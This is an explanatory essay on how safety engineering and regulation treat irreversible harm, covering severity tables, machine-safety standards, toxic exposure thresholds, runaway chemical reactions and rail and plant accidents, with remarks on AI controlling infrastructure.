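# Irreversibility as a safety criterion: how engineering and regulation have used it, and what carries over to AI that controls buildings and infrastructure

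## What engineers mean by an irreversible failure

Safety engineers often distinguish between failures that can be put right afterwards and those that cannot. Regulators make the same distinction, which appears in military severity tables, aircraft certification, nuclear waste laws and the European Union's AI Act. It can determine how much protection a designer must provide or how soon an operator must report an accident. It is also an obvious safety criterion to consider for AI systems that control cooling plants, doors, pumps and power supplies, since nobody expects these systems to run without ever failing.

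### Three senses of "reversible"

Engineers apply the word "reversible" to actions, to states of a system and to harms, often without saying which they mean. An operator who closes a valve can undo the action by reopening it. An overheated server room can return to its earlier state by cooling down. A mild burn is a reversible harm because it heals.

A controller might stop a teaching laboratory's ventilation fan for ten minutes while students are working with a solvent. One command restarts the fan, but the air takes longer to clear. If the fan replaces the room's air six times an hour, the air mixes well and no more solvent evaporates, about 37% of the vapour remains ten minutes after the restart and about 5% after half an hour. Whether the students recover depends on what they breathed. One solvent might give them a headache that is gone by evening. Another, at a high enough concentration,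 could permanently damage their lungs, and restarting the fan and clearing the air would not reverse that injury.

An action can also be impossible to undo without causing lasting harm. Suppose the motor burns out during the stop, so that no command can restart the fan. A technician opens the windows, and the vapour clears before it does anyone lasting harm. A vendor who promises that every command can be undone has therefore promised very little about the air or the health of the people breathing it.

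Safety rules mostly concern the harm a failure causes. Harm is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it would be so expensive or slow that the rule treats it as permanent. A failure is recoverable if people or automatic equipment can return the system to safe operation before irreversible harm occurs. Stopping the laboratory fan was a recoverable failure only for the first few minutes.

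### Hazard, severity and likelihood

*System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012), a US Department of Defense standard, defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to death, injury, damage to equipment or damage to the environment. Solvent vapour in an unventilated room is a hazard even when the room is empty. Severity is the size of the consequences if an accident happens, probability (or likelihood) is the chance that it happens, and risk combines the two. Analysts rate severity and likelihood separately, which matters for irreversibility because a low likelihood of a permanent lung injury does not make the injury any less permanent.

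Standards differ on what counts as harm. IEC 61511, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for automatic safety systems at chemical plants and similar sites, limits harm to physical injury or damage to people's health, including injury that follows from damage to property or the environment (IEC, 2003). A ruined compressor is a loss under the military definition, but under IEC 61511 it counts as harm only if somebody gets hurt. Two engineers can therefore disagree about whether a failure did irreversible harm merely because they work from different standards.

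In the second edition of the same standard, the probability of harm now includes whether people are exposed, whether the dangerous event occurs, and whether people can avoid or limit the harm, according to Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017), a white paper from a process-safety consultancy. Reversibility therefore affects both parts of the rating, because a good chance of recovering in time lowers the likelihood, while the permanence of an injury raises the severity. An analyst who lowers both because the students could run out of the room has counted their escape twice.

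### Safe states and the railway brake

A safe state is a condition that a system can enter and stay in without causing harm, but it is safe only with respect to a particular hazard. For example, stopping the fan protects a mechanic whose hand is near the drive belt but endangers the student at the bench. IEC allows for this by tying each safety function to a specific hazardous event.

A design is fail-safe if loss of power, signal or a component puts the system into its safe state. The textbook example is the automatic air brake that George Westinghouse devised for trains in the 1870s. *Electronically Controlled Pneumatic Brake Systems* (US Federal Railroad Administration, 2008) explains how it works. A compressor on the locomotive fills a pipe that runs the length of the train, and the pipe fills a reservoir on each car to 90 pounds per square inch (psi). To brake, the driver lets air out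 of the pipe. When the pressure falls, a valve on each car sends air from that car's reservoir into a brake cylinder, which presses the brake shoes against the wheels. A drop of 26 psi in the pipe produces full ordinary braking, with about 65 psi in the cylinder.

The brakes can also apply without the driver letting the air out. If the train breaks in two, the hoses between the cars separate, the pressure in the pipe falls to zero and the brakes go into emergency. The newer electronic version sends its commands by wire but works on the same principle, triggering an emergency stop after five consecutive seconds without communication.

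The air brake is less good at *staying* in its safe state. On the night of 3 February 2019, a 112-car Canadian Pacific grain train was descending Field Hill in British Columbia at below −25 °C. It could not hold the 15 mph limit, and at 21 mph the crew applied the emergency brake. The train stopped at about 9:50 pm, but its brake cylinders were leaking. Kathy Fox and Dan Holbrook of Canada's Transportation Safety Board reported that the brakes were working at 60 to 62% of full effectiveness when the train stopped, and at less than 40% about three hours later (Fox and Holbrook (2022), in *Release of investigation report R19C0015*). By the time the train began to creep forward at 12:42 am, the average cylinder pressure had probably fallen below 31 psi, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Backgrounder (R19C0015)* (2022). The train reached 53 mph and derailed at a sharp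 curve before a river bridge, killing the three members of the relief crew.

The railway had chosen to hold the train with retaining valves on 84 cars, which keep air in the brake cylinders. It had not added hand brakes, which need no air. The train had passed a brake test before leaving Calgary, but Fox and Holbrook point out that the test checks whether brakes apply and release and doesn't measure how hard they grip, especially in extreme cold. The board recommended automatic parking brakes, which lock mechanically when the brake pipe loses pressure and can hold a train on a steep grade indefinitely.

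The train that destroyed part of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013 relied partly on a brake that was the reverse of fail-safe, because losing power gradually released it. The train stood on a slope, held by some hand brakes and by a locomotive air brake that needed a running engine to maintain its air supply. After a fire on the locomotive, people at the scene shut the engine down, and the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's reconstruction has the train starting to move about 59 minutes later. The derailment killed 47 people, the board reported in *TSB identifies systemic problems leading to Lac-Mégantic train accident* (2014).

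### When there is nowhere to stop

For most machines the safe state is "off". The chipmaker Analog Devices, in *The Importance of Time*, an article on safety timing, gives stopping the motor as the typical safe state, with one exception for an aeroplane in flight. An aeroplane needs forward motion to produce lift, so its safe state is on the ground, and the crew has to keep control until it lands, whatever has failed. The IEC adds in a note to its definition of a safe state that some safe states exist only while something keeps controlling the process, for a short time or indefinitely.

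Such systems need a fail-operational design, which keeps them working after a fault, perhaps in a reduced way. *Dependable and Safety-Critical Systems*, a set of course slides from NC State, describes this as much harder to provide than a system that shuts itself down.

The difference also changes how much warning people get. An emergency valve that is stuck open does no harm until somebody needs it shut, and an inspector may find the fault first. The IEC calls this demand mode. A safety function that must act all the time works in continuous mode. Its failure leads to the hazard without any further fault unless somebody intervenes, and the time to intervene starts running when the function fails.

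### The point of no return

The point of no return is the state or moment after which no available action can prevent the harm. An action counts here only once it is complete: a valve protects nobody while it is still closing. Let *T* be the time from the failure to the point of no return. Then the failure is recoverable only if

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < T$$

and the time margin is *T* minus the sum on the left.

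In the laboratory example, if vapour builds up steadily once the fan stops and reaches a harmful level after eight minutes, a sensor set at half that level raises an alarm after four. If a technician then needs three minutes to notice the alarm and decide what to do, and the fan takes thirty seconds to start, the fan is running after seven and a half minutes, with thirty seconds to spare. If a phone call delays the technician by another minute, the vapour reaches a harmful level before the fan is running, even though the fan, the sensor and the restart command all work.

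Process engineers use a standard quantity close to *T*, called process safety time. In the second edition of IEC 61511, as Primatech reports it, this is the time between a failure in the process or its ordinary control system and the dangerous event that would follow if the safety function did nothing. The time available to act is shorter because processes lag. For example, a hot vessel does not cool the instant its cooling valve opens. If the process safety time is *P* and the lag is *L*, the action has to be complete by *P* − *L*, so the point of no return comes before the dangerous event. In the definition that Analog Devices quotes from the related standard IEC 61508, the period ends at the time by which the action must be complete, so it already accounts for the lag.

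Both sides of the inequality need pessimistic numbers. The OPC Foundation, which publishes specifications for industrial communication, defines the response time as the worst-case time from the triggering of the sensor to the safe state, with errors or failures present. That definition excludes the time before a measured value reaches its trip point, the limit that sets off an automatic shutdown. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from a refining trade magazine, counts this earlier time separately, and only the time left after it is available for the response.

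An engineer can gain margin by setting the trip point lower, but this causes more shutdowns when nothing is wrong. Another way is to remove slow parts from the loop. In NC State's example of excess current in a motor, the main control program would eventually detect the problem, but perhaps too late to prevent damage, so a simple dedicated circuit cuts the power instead.

A long *T* helps little if people don't know they are approaching the point of no return. On Field Hill *T* was nearly three hours, apparently long enough for people to set hand brakes, but detection failed. The locomotives had been supplying unusual amounts of air after the brakes went on, a possible sign of leakage. According to Fox and Holbrook, the crew discussed this with the trainmaster, who did not recognise it as a problem. The relief crew reached the train at 12:20 am, 22 minutes before it moved.

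The Department of Defense uses the same idea to grade software. Its highest category of control covers software that commands potentially dangerous hardware where no planned detection and intervention is possible before an accident. The next category down includes software that leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to intervene. The department holds that nobody can estimate a software function's failure probability from historical data, as they would for hardware, so it partly relies instead on how much time is available to intervene and who or what can use it.

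### How a hazard analysis proceeds

Analysts find these failures and deadlines through hazard analysis. For the laboratory, an analyst using failure modes and effects analysis would list parts such as the motor, its power supply, the controller and the vapour sensor, ask how each can fail, and trace the consequences. She can also use fault tree analysis, which starts from the injured student and works back to the combinations of failures that could have caused the injury. Engineers can check the analysis by making components fail on purpose and seeing whether the safeguards respond.

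Next she rates severity and likelihood and chooses safeguards. The Department of Defense ranks the options by effectiveness:

1. Remove the hazard, say by switching to a harmless solvent.
2. Change the design to reduce the severity or the likelihood, for instance by keeping smaller quantities in the room.
3. Add an engineered device, such as an interlock (a device that blocks an action unless stated conditions hold) that keeps the solvent cabinet shut while the fan is off.
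4. Install an alarm.
5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

For the more severe hazards, the department advises against relying on the last option alone. Engineers then verify that the safeguards work, and a designated authority formally accepts the remaining risk before anyone is exposed to it.

None of this helps if nobody starts it. Train crews had reported poor braking on Field Hill in cold weather for several years, and Fox and Holbrook say the company closed the reports each year without a risk assessment.

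Reversibility is also a matter of degree when engineers rate severity, because people can repair a great deal of damage with enough money and time. The Department of Defense adds up the costs of repair or replacement, environmental cleanup, injury, liabilities and fines, and puts a loss of $10 million or more in the same top severity category as a death. The loss of a cooling plant can therefore rank as catastrophic even if contractors could rebuild it completely. Repair time matters separately from cost. If a cheap part takes four months to arrive, a hospital can be without cooling for that long, and patients may suffer permanent harm.

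The department's standard separates reversible from irreversible environmental damage, but its list of mandatory definitions includes neither word. Analysts therefore have to decide for themselves how long recovery can take before damage counts as irreversible. For example, they have to decide whether a polluted stream that will recover in thirty years is irreversibly damaged.

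## Machine safety and severity tables that separate permanent from temporary harm

The analyst's decision about the stream matters because the severity table in MIL-STD-882E uses reversibility to tell its top two grades of environmental damage apart. The Department of Defense has four categories, each of which covers people, the environment and money:

| Category | People | Environment | Financial loss |
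|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible significant impact | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | Reversible significant impact | $1 million to under $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | Reversible moderate impact | $100,000 to under $1 million |
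| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working day | Minimal impact | Under $100,000 |

Suppose the damage to the stream is significant. If the analyst decides that thirty years counts as irreversible, the damage is catastrophic; otherwise it is critical. She then combines that category with a likelihood to get a risk rating. If the likelihood is "occasional", irreversible damage is a high risk and reversible damage is a serious one. If it is "remote", irreversible damage is a serious risk and reversible damage is a medium one. Reversibility doesn't change the rating at the ends of the likelihood scale, where frequent or probable damage is a high risk either way and improbable damage is a medium one.

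The rating also determines who has to accept the risk. A military service's acquisition executive accepts high risks, a program executive officer accepts serious ones, and the program manager can accept medium ones. Calling the stream's damage irreversible can therefore move the decision from the program manager, who is trying to deliver on time, to a more senior official.

Revision E of the system safety standard MIL-STD-882 dates from 2012. With one change, it is still listed as the current version in Document Center's catalogue (*MIL-STD-882 › System Safety*), and a 2026 supplement to the US Air Force's safety rules cites it (*DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP*). Reviewers had found 62 gaps in the standard by 2024, and the Air Force will prepare a revision F if they recommend one and the department approves (DeLuca, 2024).

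### The risk graph for machine controls

ISO 13849-1, an international standard for machine controls, asks how reliable a particular safety function has to be. One such function stops a closing gate when its edge touches somebody. The designer answers three questions, as IFA (2017), the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains:

- **Severity.** S1 means a slight, normally reversible injury. S2 means a serious, normally irreversible injury or death. The designer considers the usual consequences of such accidents and how people normally heal.
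- **Exposure.** F2 applies if people enter the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes, or spend more than a twentieth of the machine's operating time there. Otherwise the answer is F1. Ten people who each enter once count the same as one person who enters ten times.
- **Avoidance.** P1 means that people can avoid the hazard under specific conditions, and P2 that they scarcely can.

The answers lead to a required performance level, from a to e. Each level has an upper limit on the average rate at which the safety function may fail dangerously, shown here in failures per hour:

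| | F1, P1 | F1, P2 | F2, P1 | F2, P2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | a (10⁻⁴) | b (10⁻⁵) | b (10⁻⁵) | c (3 × 10⁻⁶) |
| S2 | c (3 × 10⁻⁶) | d (10⁻⁶) | d (10⁻⁶) | e (10⁻⁷) |

Moving from S1 to S2 always raises the requirement by two levels, while a worse answer on either exposure or avoidance raises it by one, so severity counts as much as the other two combined. For example, the graph assigns level c both to a bruise that people constantly risk and cannot avoid and to a death that they seldom risk and can avoid.

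A designer is assessing a fast motorised gate at the entrance to a small car park. People walk through the path of the closing edge a few times a day, so exposure is rated F1. The gate moves too quickly for them to get out of the way, so avoidance is rated P2. If she expects bruises, severity is S1 and the gate needs level b. If she expects crushed hands or worse, severity is S2 and the gate needs level d. Moving from b to d lowers the permitted rate of dangerous failures from under 10⁻⁵ to under 10⁻⁶ per hour.

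For an owner with 1,000 such gates running all year, the limits allow about 88 dangerous failures a year at level b and about 9 at level d. A dangerous failure means that a gate no longer stops for a person, so it hurts someone only if they are in the way before anyone repairs it. Designers often reach level d by duplicating the sensor and the circuit that cuts the motor and having the two copies check each other, so requiring level d adds to the cost of every gate.

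IFA rates the crushing and shearing points on powered gates S2 because the injuries can be severe or fatal. With that rating, an ordinary gate, which people can step away from, needs level c, and a fast one needs level d. To justify an S1 rating, a designer would probably have to show that the gate closes too gently to cause lasting injury even when its controls fail.

In judging whether a person could avoid harm, the designer may count their chance of stepping clear, but not the help of a control component, because that component might be what has failed. IFA gives the example of rollers that turn towards an operator's hand and cannot draw it in during normal running. A control fault could reverse the rotation, so the designer has to assume the rollers can draw the hand in. Emergency stops and devices that free a trapped person don't lower the requirement either. On a paper-cutting guillotine,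 springs lift the blade and the clamping bar to release anyone caught, but IFA still demands level e for the functions that keep hands out.

### Who gets to choose the answers

DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), by three IFA engineers, explains that the current edition gives designers more help in judging whether a hazard can be avoided. A hazard that arises too fast, leaves no room to escape or cannot be noticed now justifies P2 on that ground alone. High speed is one of these grounds in the scoring table that the safety-equipment maker Pilz reproduces in *EN ISO 13849-1*, so the fast gate gets P2.

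The designer may also lower the final result by one level if a hazardous event is unlikely. That would lower the fast gate's result from d to c and cancel half the effect of rating the injury irreversible. The 2023 edition requires the designer to justify and document this step, but DGUV notes that the edition no longer explains how to establish that an event is unlikely.

The graph is only guidance, and a committee that writes a standard for one type of machine can set the level directly. IFA describes a printing press on which maintenance workers turn the cylinders by holding down a button, with the guard door open and the speed limited. Entrapment would cause severe injury, but at that speed workers can get clear, so the graph gives level c. The printing-machine standard requires level d. IFA regrets this and says the committee ignored the protection that the speed limit already provided.

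The European Union listed the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 in its Official Journal in May 2024, and the 2015 edition can still be used until 15 May 2027. Pilz expects the changeover to come sooner in practice, because a new Machinery Regulation replaces the current directive on 20 January 2027. Lundteigen (2026) says in the Norwegian course text *Machine Safety* that the regulation brings new rules on autonomous machines and the safe use of AI. DGUV says ISO 13849-1 contains no specific requirements for AI software.

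### Four grades of injury

IEC 62061, the other main standard for machine controls, splits each side of the line in two. Pilz's *IEC 62061* sets out the grades:

- **4:** irreversible, such as death or the loss of an eye or arm
- **3:** irreversible, such as broken limbs or the loss of a finger
- **2:** reversible, but needing a medical practitioner
- **1:** reversible with first aid

The designer also scores exposure, the probability of a hazardous event and the chance of avoiding harm, then adds the three scores. The total and the severity grade determine the required safety integrity level (SIL), which again limits the rate of dangerous failures. In Pilz's example, a grade 3 injury with scores of 4, 5 and 5, which total 14, requires SIL 3. This is the strictest level for machines and allows fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. The current text is the 2021 edition with a 2024 amendment,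 as the British edition shows (BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2024)).

The three standards disagree about the same injuries. For a single injured person, they come out roughly as follows:

| Outcome | MIL-STD-882E | ISO 13849-1 | IEC 62061 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Catastrophic | S2 | 4 |
| Lost arm | Critical | S2 | 4 |
| Lost finger | Critical | S2 | 3 |
| Broken arm that heals after weeks off work | Marginal | S2 | 3 |
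| Cut that needs a doctor but no time off | Negligible | S1 | 2 |

Most broken arms heal, yet IEC 62061 explicitly classifies a broken limb as irreversible. Under ISO 13849-1, IFA similarly gives an S2 rating to a weaving machine that could crush or break an operator's fingers. "Irreversible" in these tables seems to mean something closer to "too serious to rely on healing". The *EU Injury Severity Rating Table*, a consumer-product injury table reproduced by the Australian Department of Infrastructure, avoids this problem by grading fractures separately, with a broken finger, wrist or arm one step below a broken ankle, leg or hip.

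### Exposure limits around hazardous plants

Public authorities make a similar distinction when they plan for toxic gas releases. In the United States, expert committees set acute exposure guideline levels (AEGLs), which the Environmental Protection Agency publishes. Above AEGL-1, people may feel discomfort or irritation, but the effects are reversible once exposure ends. Above AEGL-2, they could suffer irreversible or other serious, long-lasting effects, or become less able to escape. Above AEGL-3, the effects could be life-threatening.

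For ammonia, which many large cooling plants use as a refrigerant, the one-hour AEGL-1, AEGL-2 and AEGL-3 values are 30, 160 and 1,100 parts per million (ppm). The AEGL-2 value falls from 220 ppm for ten minutes of exposure to 110 ppm for eight hours.

France has a threshold for irreversible effects, the *seuil des effets irréversibles*. For ammonia, the French industrial-risk institute INERIS set it at 354 ppm for one hour and 866 ppm for ten minutes. An hour's exposure to 250 ppm would be well above the American AEGL-2 threshold and well below the French one. Two competent authorities have therefore set thresholds for irreversible harm that differ by more than a factor of two for the same gas. Some of the gap probably comes from the definitions, since AEGL-2 also covers loss of the ability to escape and is meant to protect unusually susceptible people.

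The French threshold for irreversible effects marks the edge of the zone of "significant" danger around a plant, which planners use when they restrict building nearby. Two higher thresholds mark where about 1% and 5% of exposed people would die. Under a ministerial order of 29 September 2005, an accident's severity grade depends on how many people are in each zone. An accident gets the top grade if it exposes more than 10 people above the 5% threshold, more than 100 above the 1% threshold, or more than 1,000 above the threshold for irreversible effects. The order thus sets how many people at risk of permanent injury count the same as one person at a given risk of death, which neither machine standard does.

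### Software that takes irreversible actions

These tables distinguish permanent from temporary harm. In guidance on contracts for reliable software, the US Department of Defense (2023) applies the distinction to actions instead. It notes that software does not wear out as hardware does, and can cause a failure while it is still running. The first way it lists for software to do this is by "executing irreversible actions or decisions that contribute to a hazardous event".

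A cooling controller that opens a valve and releases ammonia into a plant room may be working exactly as programmed, so a record of its crashes would not show a problem. The controller can close the valve again, but it can't recover the gas. The EU AI Act also uses the word "irreversible" for harm other than injury, applying it to disruption of critical infrastructure.

The guidance is useful because engineers can't work out a program's failure rate from past records, as the department's safety standard notes. A program with a design error may run for years and then issue the same wrong command every time certain conditions arise. ISO 13849-1 partly allows for this. IFA explains that designers must meet the failure rate and also take measures against software errors and other systematic faults. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a guide for defence procurement staff, says that system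 safety work must also assess the hazards of autonomy and AI.

An engineer could apply the Defense Department's warning by listing every command the software can issue and identifying those that no later command can undo. This would not be a complete safety analysis, because a reversible command can still cause permanent harm, as with the laboratory fan.

### What a two-way split loses

The weaving machine and the fast gate are both rated S2, F1 and P2, so both need level d, even though the weaving machine might break a finger and the gate might kill a child. Either the weaving machine has more protection than a broken finger warrants, or the gate has less than a death warrants. The severity question does not distinguish between the two machines or account for how many people one failure could injure.

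The word "normally" can also lead a designer to overlook rare permanent injuries. A slow, heavy door usually leaves a bruise, but it could also knock over an elderly visitor and break her hip. A designer who considers the usual consequence would choose S1. In a care home, hip fractures may be common enough to require S2, so the same door could need a different safety function depending on who uses it.

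Louis Anthony Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, argued more generally against tables that combine ranked categories of severity and likelihood. He showed that such a table can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and can even rate the smaller of two risks higher. The errors are worst when severe accidents are rare and mild ones are common, as one would expect with most machinery.

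IEC 62061 has a related weakness, because it adds numbers that only rank categories as if they were measurements. For short exposures, moving up one point on the frequency scale typically means people are exposed between 14 and 26 times as often. Moving from "probable" to "impossible" on the avoidance scale adds four points. If people avoid harm nine times in ten when avoidance is probable, making avoidance impossible multiplies injuries by ten. That tenfold change therefore counts four times as much as a roughly twentyfold change in exposure.

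Defenders of the simple split can answer some of this. IFA accepts that the injuries possible in one danger zone vary widely, but says that only the S1/S2 distinction is relevant to the requirements for the control system. That is reasonable for a gate, because the same gate may catch a fingertip or a neck and the designer cannot control which. Grouping every permanent injury with death prevents her from arguing for a lower requirement by predicting that people will lose only fingers. There are also only five performance levels to assign, so a finer severity scale would often lead to the same level.

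The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical-device manufacturers, treats reversibility as one of many criteria for severity, alongside days in hospital, degree of disability, pain and lost life expectancy. Together these cover much more of what matters to a patient than reversibility alone. But each manufacturer has to choose its own cut-offs, such as how many days in hospital or what percentage of disability makes an injury critical, so two manufacturers could grade the same injury differently.

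Consistency is the better argument for two severity grades, although the evidence for it is thin. IFA finds that its results for gates, driverless transport vehicles and weaving machines match the levels in the standards that committees wrote for those machines. The printing press is the exception. The agreement would be weaker evidence if the committees had used the same graph or a similar one. A shared convention can stop two engineers from arguing about every injury. If both follow IFA, both will rate a broken finger S2, even though a doctor would expect most broken fingers to heal within weeks.

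## Chemical reactors: the temperature beyond which cooling cannot catch up

The machine standards define irreversible injury largely by convention, but for a chemical reactor, engineers can calculate much of what counts as irreversible. Above a certain temperature, the available cooling can no longer stop the reaction from heating itself. Chemists can estimate that temperature from laboratory measurements before the plant is built.

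### How a reaction runs away

Many industrial reactions are exothermic, meaning they give off heat. Manufacturers remove the heat by running cold water through a jacket around the vessel or through coils inside it. The mixture loses heat in proportion to the temperature difference between it and the water, but the heat from the reaction rises roughly exponentially with temperature. Cooling that is more than sufficient at one temperature therefore becomes insufficient at a higher one, as the JRC, the European Commission's research service, explains. The reaction then heats the mixture, which speeds up the reaction and releases heat even faster, a process engineers call a runaway reaction.

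The temperature of no return is the temperature above which the reaction releases heat faster than full cooling can remove it. It depends on the equipment as well as the chemicals. Colder cooling water raises it, and mineral scale on the cooling surfaces lowers it.

Suppose a mixture at 400 K (127 °C) releases 10 watts of heat per kilogram. Its activation energy, which measures how strongly the reaction speeds up with temperature, is 100 kJ/mol. The cooling water is at 300 K, and full cooling removes 0.2 watts per kilogram for each degree the mixture is hotter than the water.

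| Temperature | Heat released (W/kg) | Heat removed by full cooling (W/kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 K | 10 | 20 |
| 410 K | 21 | 22 |
| 420 K | 42 | 24 |
| 430 K | 81 | 26 |

The two columns cross at about 411 K, which is the temperature of no return. At 400 K the cooling system has twice the capacity it needs, but a rise of only 11 degrees uses up that reserve.

### How long the operators have

How hot the mixture could get if nobody cooled it depends on the energy it still has to release. The adiabatic temperature rise is the increase that would follow if all this energy stayed in the mixture:

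$$\Delta T_{\text{ad}} = \frac{Q}{c}$$

Here *Q* is the energy released per kilogram and *c* is the heat capacity, the energy needed to warm a kilogram by one degree. A lecture from Masaryk University (2020) gives a heat capacity of about 1.8 kJ/kg K for organic solvents and 4.2 for water. A reaction that releases 360 kJ/kg would heat a solvent mixture by 200 K and a watery one by about 86 K.

The lecture uses this rise to rate the severity of a cooling failure, and the time left for emergency measures to rate its probability. The usual measure of that time is the time to maximum rate (TMR), which runs from the loss of cooling to the moment when the reaction is going fastest:

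$$\text{TMR} = \frac{c R T^2}{qE}$$

*R* is the gas constant (8.314 J/mol K), *T* is the temperature in kelvin when cooling fails, *q* is the heat release at that temperature and *E* is the activation energy. TMR is *RT*²/*E*, roughly the temperature rise that makes the reaction 2.7 times faster, divided by *q*/*c*, the rate at which the mixture is warming at the start.

If cooling fails at 400 K, the mixture, which has a heat capacity of 1,800 J/kg K, at first warms by a third of a degree per minute. The reaction becomes 2.7 times faster with roughly every 13 degrees of warming, so the TMR is about 40 minutes. If cooling fails at 420 K, the heat release starts at 42 W/kg and the TMR is about 10 minutes.

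Operators who lose cooling at 400 K have about 22 minutes to restore it, not 40, because the uncooled mixture reaches the temperature of no return by then. Restoring full cooling after 15 minutes brings the temperature back down, but after 25 minutes the mixture keeps getting hotter even with full cooling. In the time-margin condition, *T* is therefore about 22 minutes for anyone who relies on cooling alone, and longer only with a stronger remedy. The formula assumes that the reaction uses up no raw material as it heats, so the real TMR is usually somewhat longer.

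Laboratories can measure these quantities in small heated cells. ASTM's *Calculation of Hazard Potential Figures of Merit for Thermally Unstable Materials* (2015) includes standard calculations of TMR, critical temperature and adiabatic temperature rise.

### Stoessel's criticality classes

Francis Stoessel, a process-safety engineer at TÜV SÜD in Switzerland, devised a way to rank chemical processes by which dangerous temperature the mixture would reach first if the cooling failed. In *Process thermal safety*, he uses a process's class in this ranking to choose the plant's protection.

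The method compares four temperatures, which Prach and Zhao, in *Review on hazard classification methodology*, a student project from Purdue University, define as follows:

- **Process temperature:** the normal working temperature.
- **MTSR:** the highest temperature that the intended reaction can reach by itself after cooling fails. It depends on how much unreacted material is in the vessel.
- **MTT:** the technical limit. In an open vessel this is the boiling point, and in a closed one it is the temperature at which the pressure reaches the permitted maximum.
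- **TD24:** the temperature at which a second, unwanted decomposition reaction would have a TMR of 24 hours.

If the heat in the worked example came from a decomposition, TD24 would be about 355 K, 45 degrees below the temperature at which the TMR is 40 minutes.

| Class | Order, from coolest to hottest | What happens after cooling fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MTSR, MTT, TD24 | The mixture stays below boiling and below decomposition |
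| 2 | MTSR, TD24, MTT | The same, but further heating would start decomposition before boiling |
| 3 | MTT, MTSR, TD24 | The mixture reaches the technical limit but not decomposition |
| 4 | MTT, TD24, MTSR | The mixture would decompose unless boiling or another measure holds it back |
| 5 | TD24, MTSR, MTT | Decomposition starts before boiling can help |

Classes 1 and 2 need no special measures unless the mixture stays hot for a long time. For classes 3 and 4, Prach and Zhao list backup cooling, controlled release of pressure, and evaporative cooling, in which the boiling liquid carries heat away. They also list quenching (adding something cold or something that stops the reaction) and dumping the mixture into another vessel. For class 5 they accept only quenching and dumping, and would prefer to redesign the process.

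A low boiling point can therefore make a process safer if the equipment can handle the vapour. *Criticality classes for physical operations* (Stoessel, 2025) requires engineers to calculate how the mixture behaves at the technical limit in classes 3, 4 and 5.

The classes rank temperatures, but vessels usually burst because of pressure. *Defining Criticality Classes*, by the laboratory reactor maker HEL Group, raises this weakness. Prach and Zhao add that a reaction that produces gas may reach the pressure limit well before the liquid boils, and that the relation between temperature and pressure can then be hard to predict.

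### T2 Laboratories, 2007

T2 Laboratories was a small company in Jacksonville, Florida, that made a petrol additive in a 2,450-gallon reactor. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but doesn't regulate, reconstructed the accident at T2 in *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009).

On 19 December 2007 the company was making its 175th batch. Workers loaded all the ingredients for the first step, including blocks of sodium metal and the solvent diglyme, and the operator began heating. The procedure was to turn off the heat at about 300 °F, let the reaction's own heat raise the temperature, and start cooling at about 360 °F (182 °C). The cooling system fed water from the city mains into a jacket around the vessel, where it boiled and escaped as steam.

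This time the temperature kept rising. At 1:23 pm the operator had a colleague telephone the two owners to report a cooling problem. One of them, a chemical engineer, came back and went to the control room, then to the reactor. He told a worker he thought there would be a fire, motioned people away and returned to the control room, 50 feet from the vessel. At 1:33 pm the reactor burst, and its contents exploded with the energy of about 1,400 pounds of TNT. The explosion killed the owner, the operator and two other employees, and injured 32 people, 28 of whom worked at neighbouring businesses.

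The CSB had a laboratory run T2's recipe in sealed cells and found a second reaction besides the one T2 wanted. This reaction, between the sodium and the solvent, began above about 390 °F (199 °C), only 40 °F above T2's normal temperature for the step. It heated the mixture at 2,340 °F per minute and burst the cells. The owners probably didn't know about it, since their laboratory tests had never gone above 380 °F.

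Investigators concluded that insufficient cooling was the only credible cause, though they couldn't tell which part had failed. A single stuck valve or blocked pipe would have been enough to cause the loss of cooling. The operator had no backup water immediately available, and the procedures no longer included the emergency instruction to open the supply and bypass valves fully. T2 also ran its cooling parts until they broke.

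T2's last protection was a rupture disk, a thin plate that bursts at a set pressure and opens a vent. Employees said it was set at 400 pounds per square inch (psi) above atmospheric pressure. One of the owners had sized it for the hydrogen the reaction gives off in normal operation. According to the CSB, a disk of any size at that setting would probably have failed to save the vessel once the second reaction had started. A disk set at 75 psi would probably have opened during the first reaction, early enough for the boiling liquid to carry away both heat and unreacted chemicals.

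Prach and Zhao put the process in class 5, with a TD24 of 380 °F and an MTSR of 390 °F. Both temperatures are rough estimates, but the class seems right given the sealed-cell results.

The 174 earlier batches were weak evidence of safety, because a batch only tests the second reaction if cooling fails while the mixture is hot. But three of the first ten had given warning by heating up unexpectedly, and one of those ran away. T2 changed the recipe each time and carried on, and from batch 42 it made each batch a third larger. Its one-litre laboratory reactor had needed no cooling, but a 2,450-gallon vessel of the same shape has only about 1/21 as much wall area per litre through which to lose heat.

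### Givaudan, 2024

At Givaudan's caramel-colouring plant in Louisville, Kentucky, the dangerous ingredient was sugar. CSB's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026) sets out the last 18 minutes of a batch in Reactor 6 on 12 November 2024:

| Time (pm) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:39 | The vent valve closes without a command, and pressure starts to rise |
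| 2:40 | The controller commands the valve to open fully; it stays shut while steam keeps heating the vessel |
| 2:47–2:48 | The temperature passes 300 °F; the controller shuts off the steam and turns on cooling water |
| 2:54 | Pressure reaches 75 psi, the vessel's rated maximum; the emergency relief opens, and pressure dips and then climbs again |
| 2:56 | The temperature reaches 355 °F, the vessel's other rated maximum |
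| 2:57 | The reactor bursts after a last recorded pressure of 237 psi |

The explosion collapsed the control room, killing two employees, and seriously injured three others. The reactor's 2,000-pound shell landed against a house, and property damage came to about $40 million, a quarter of it outside the plant.

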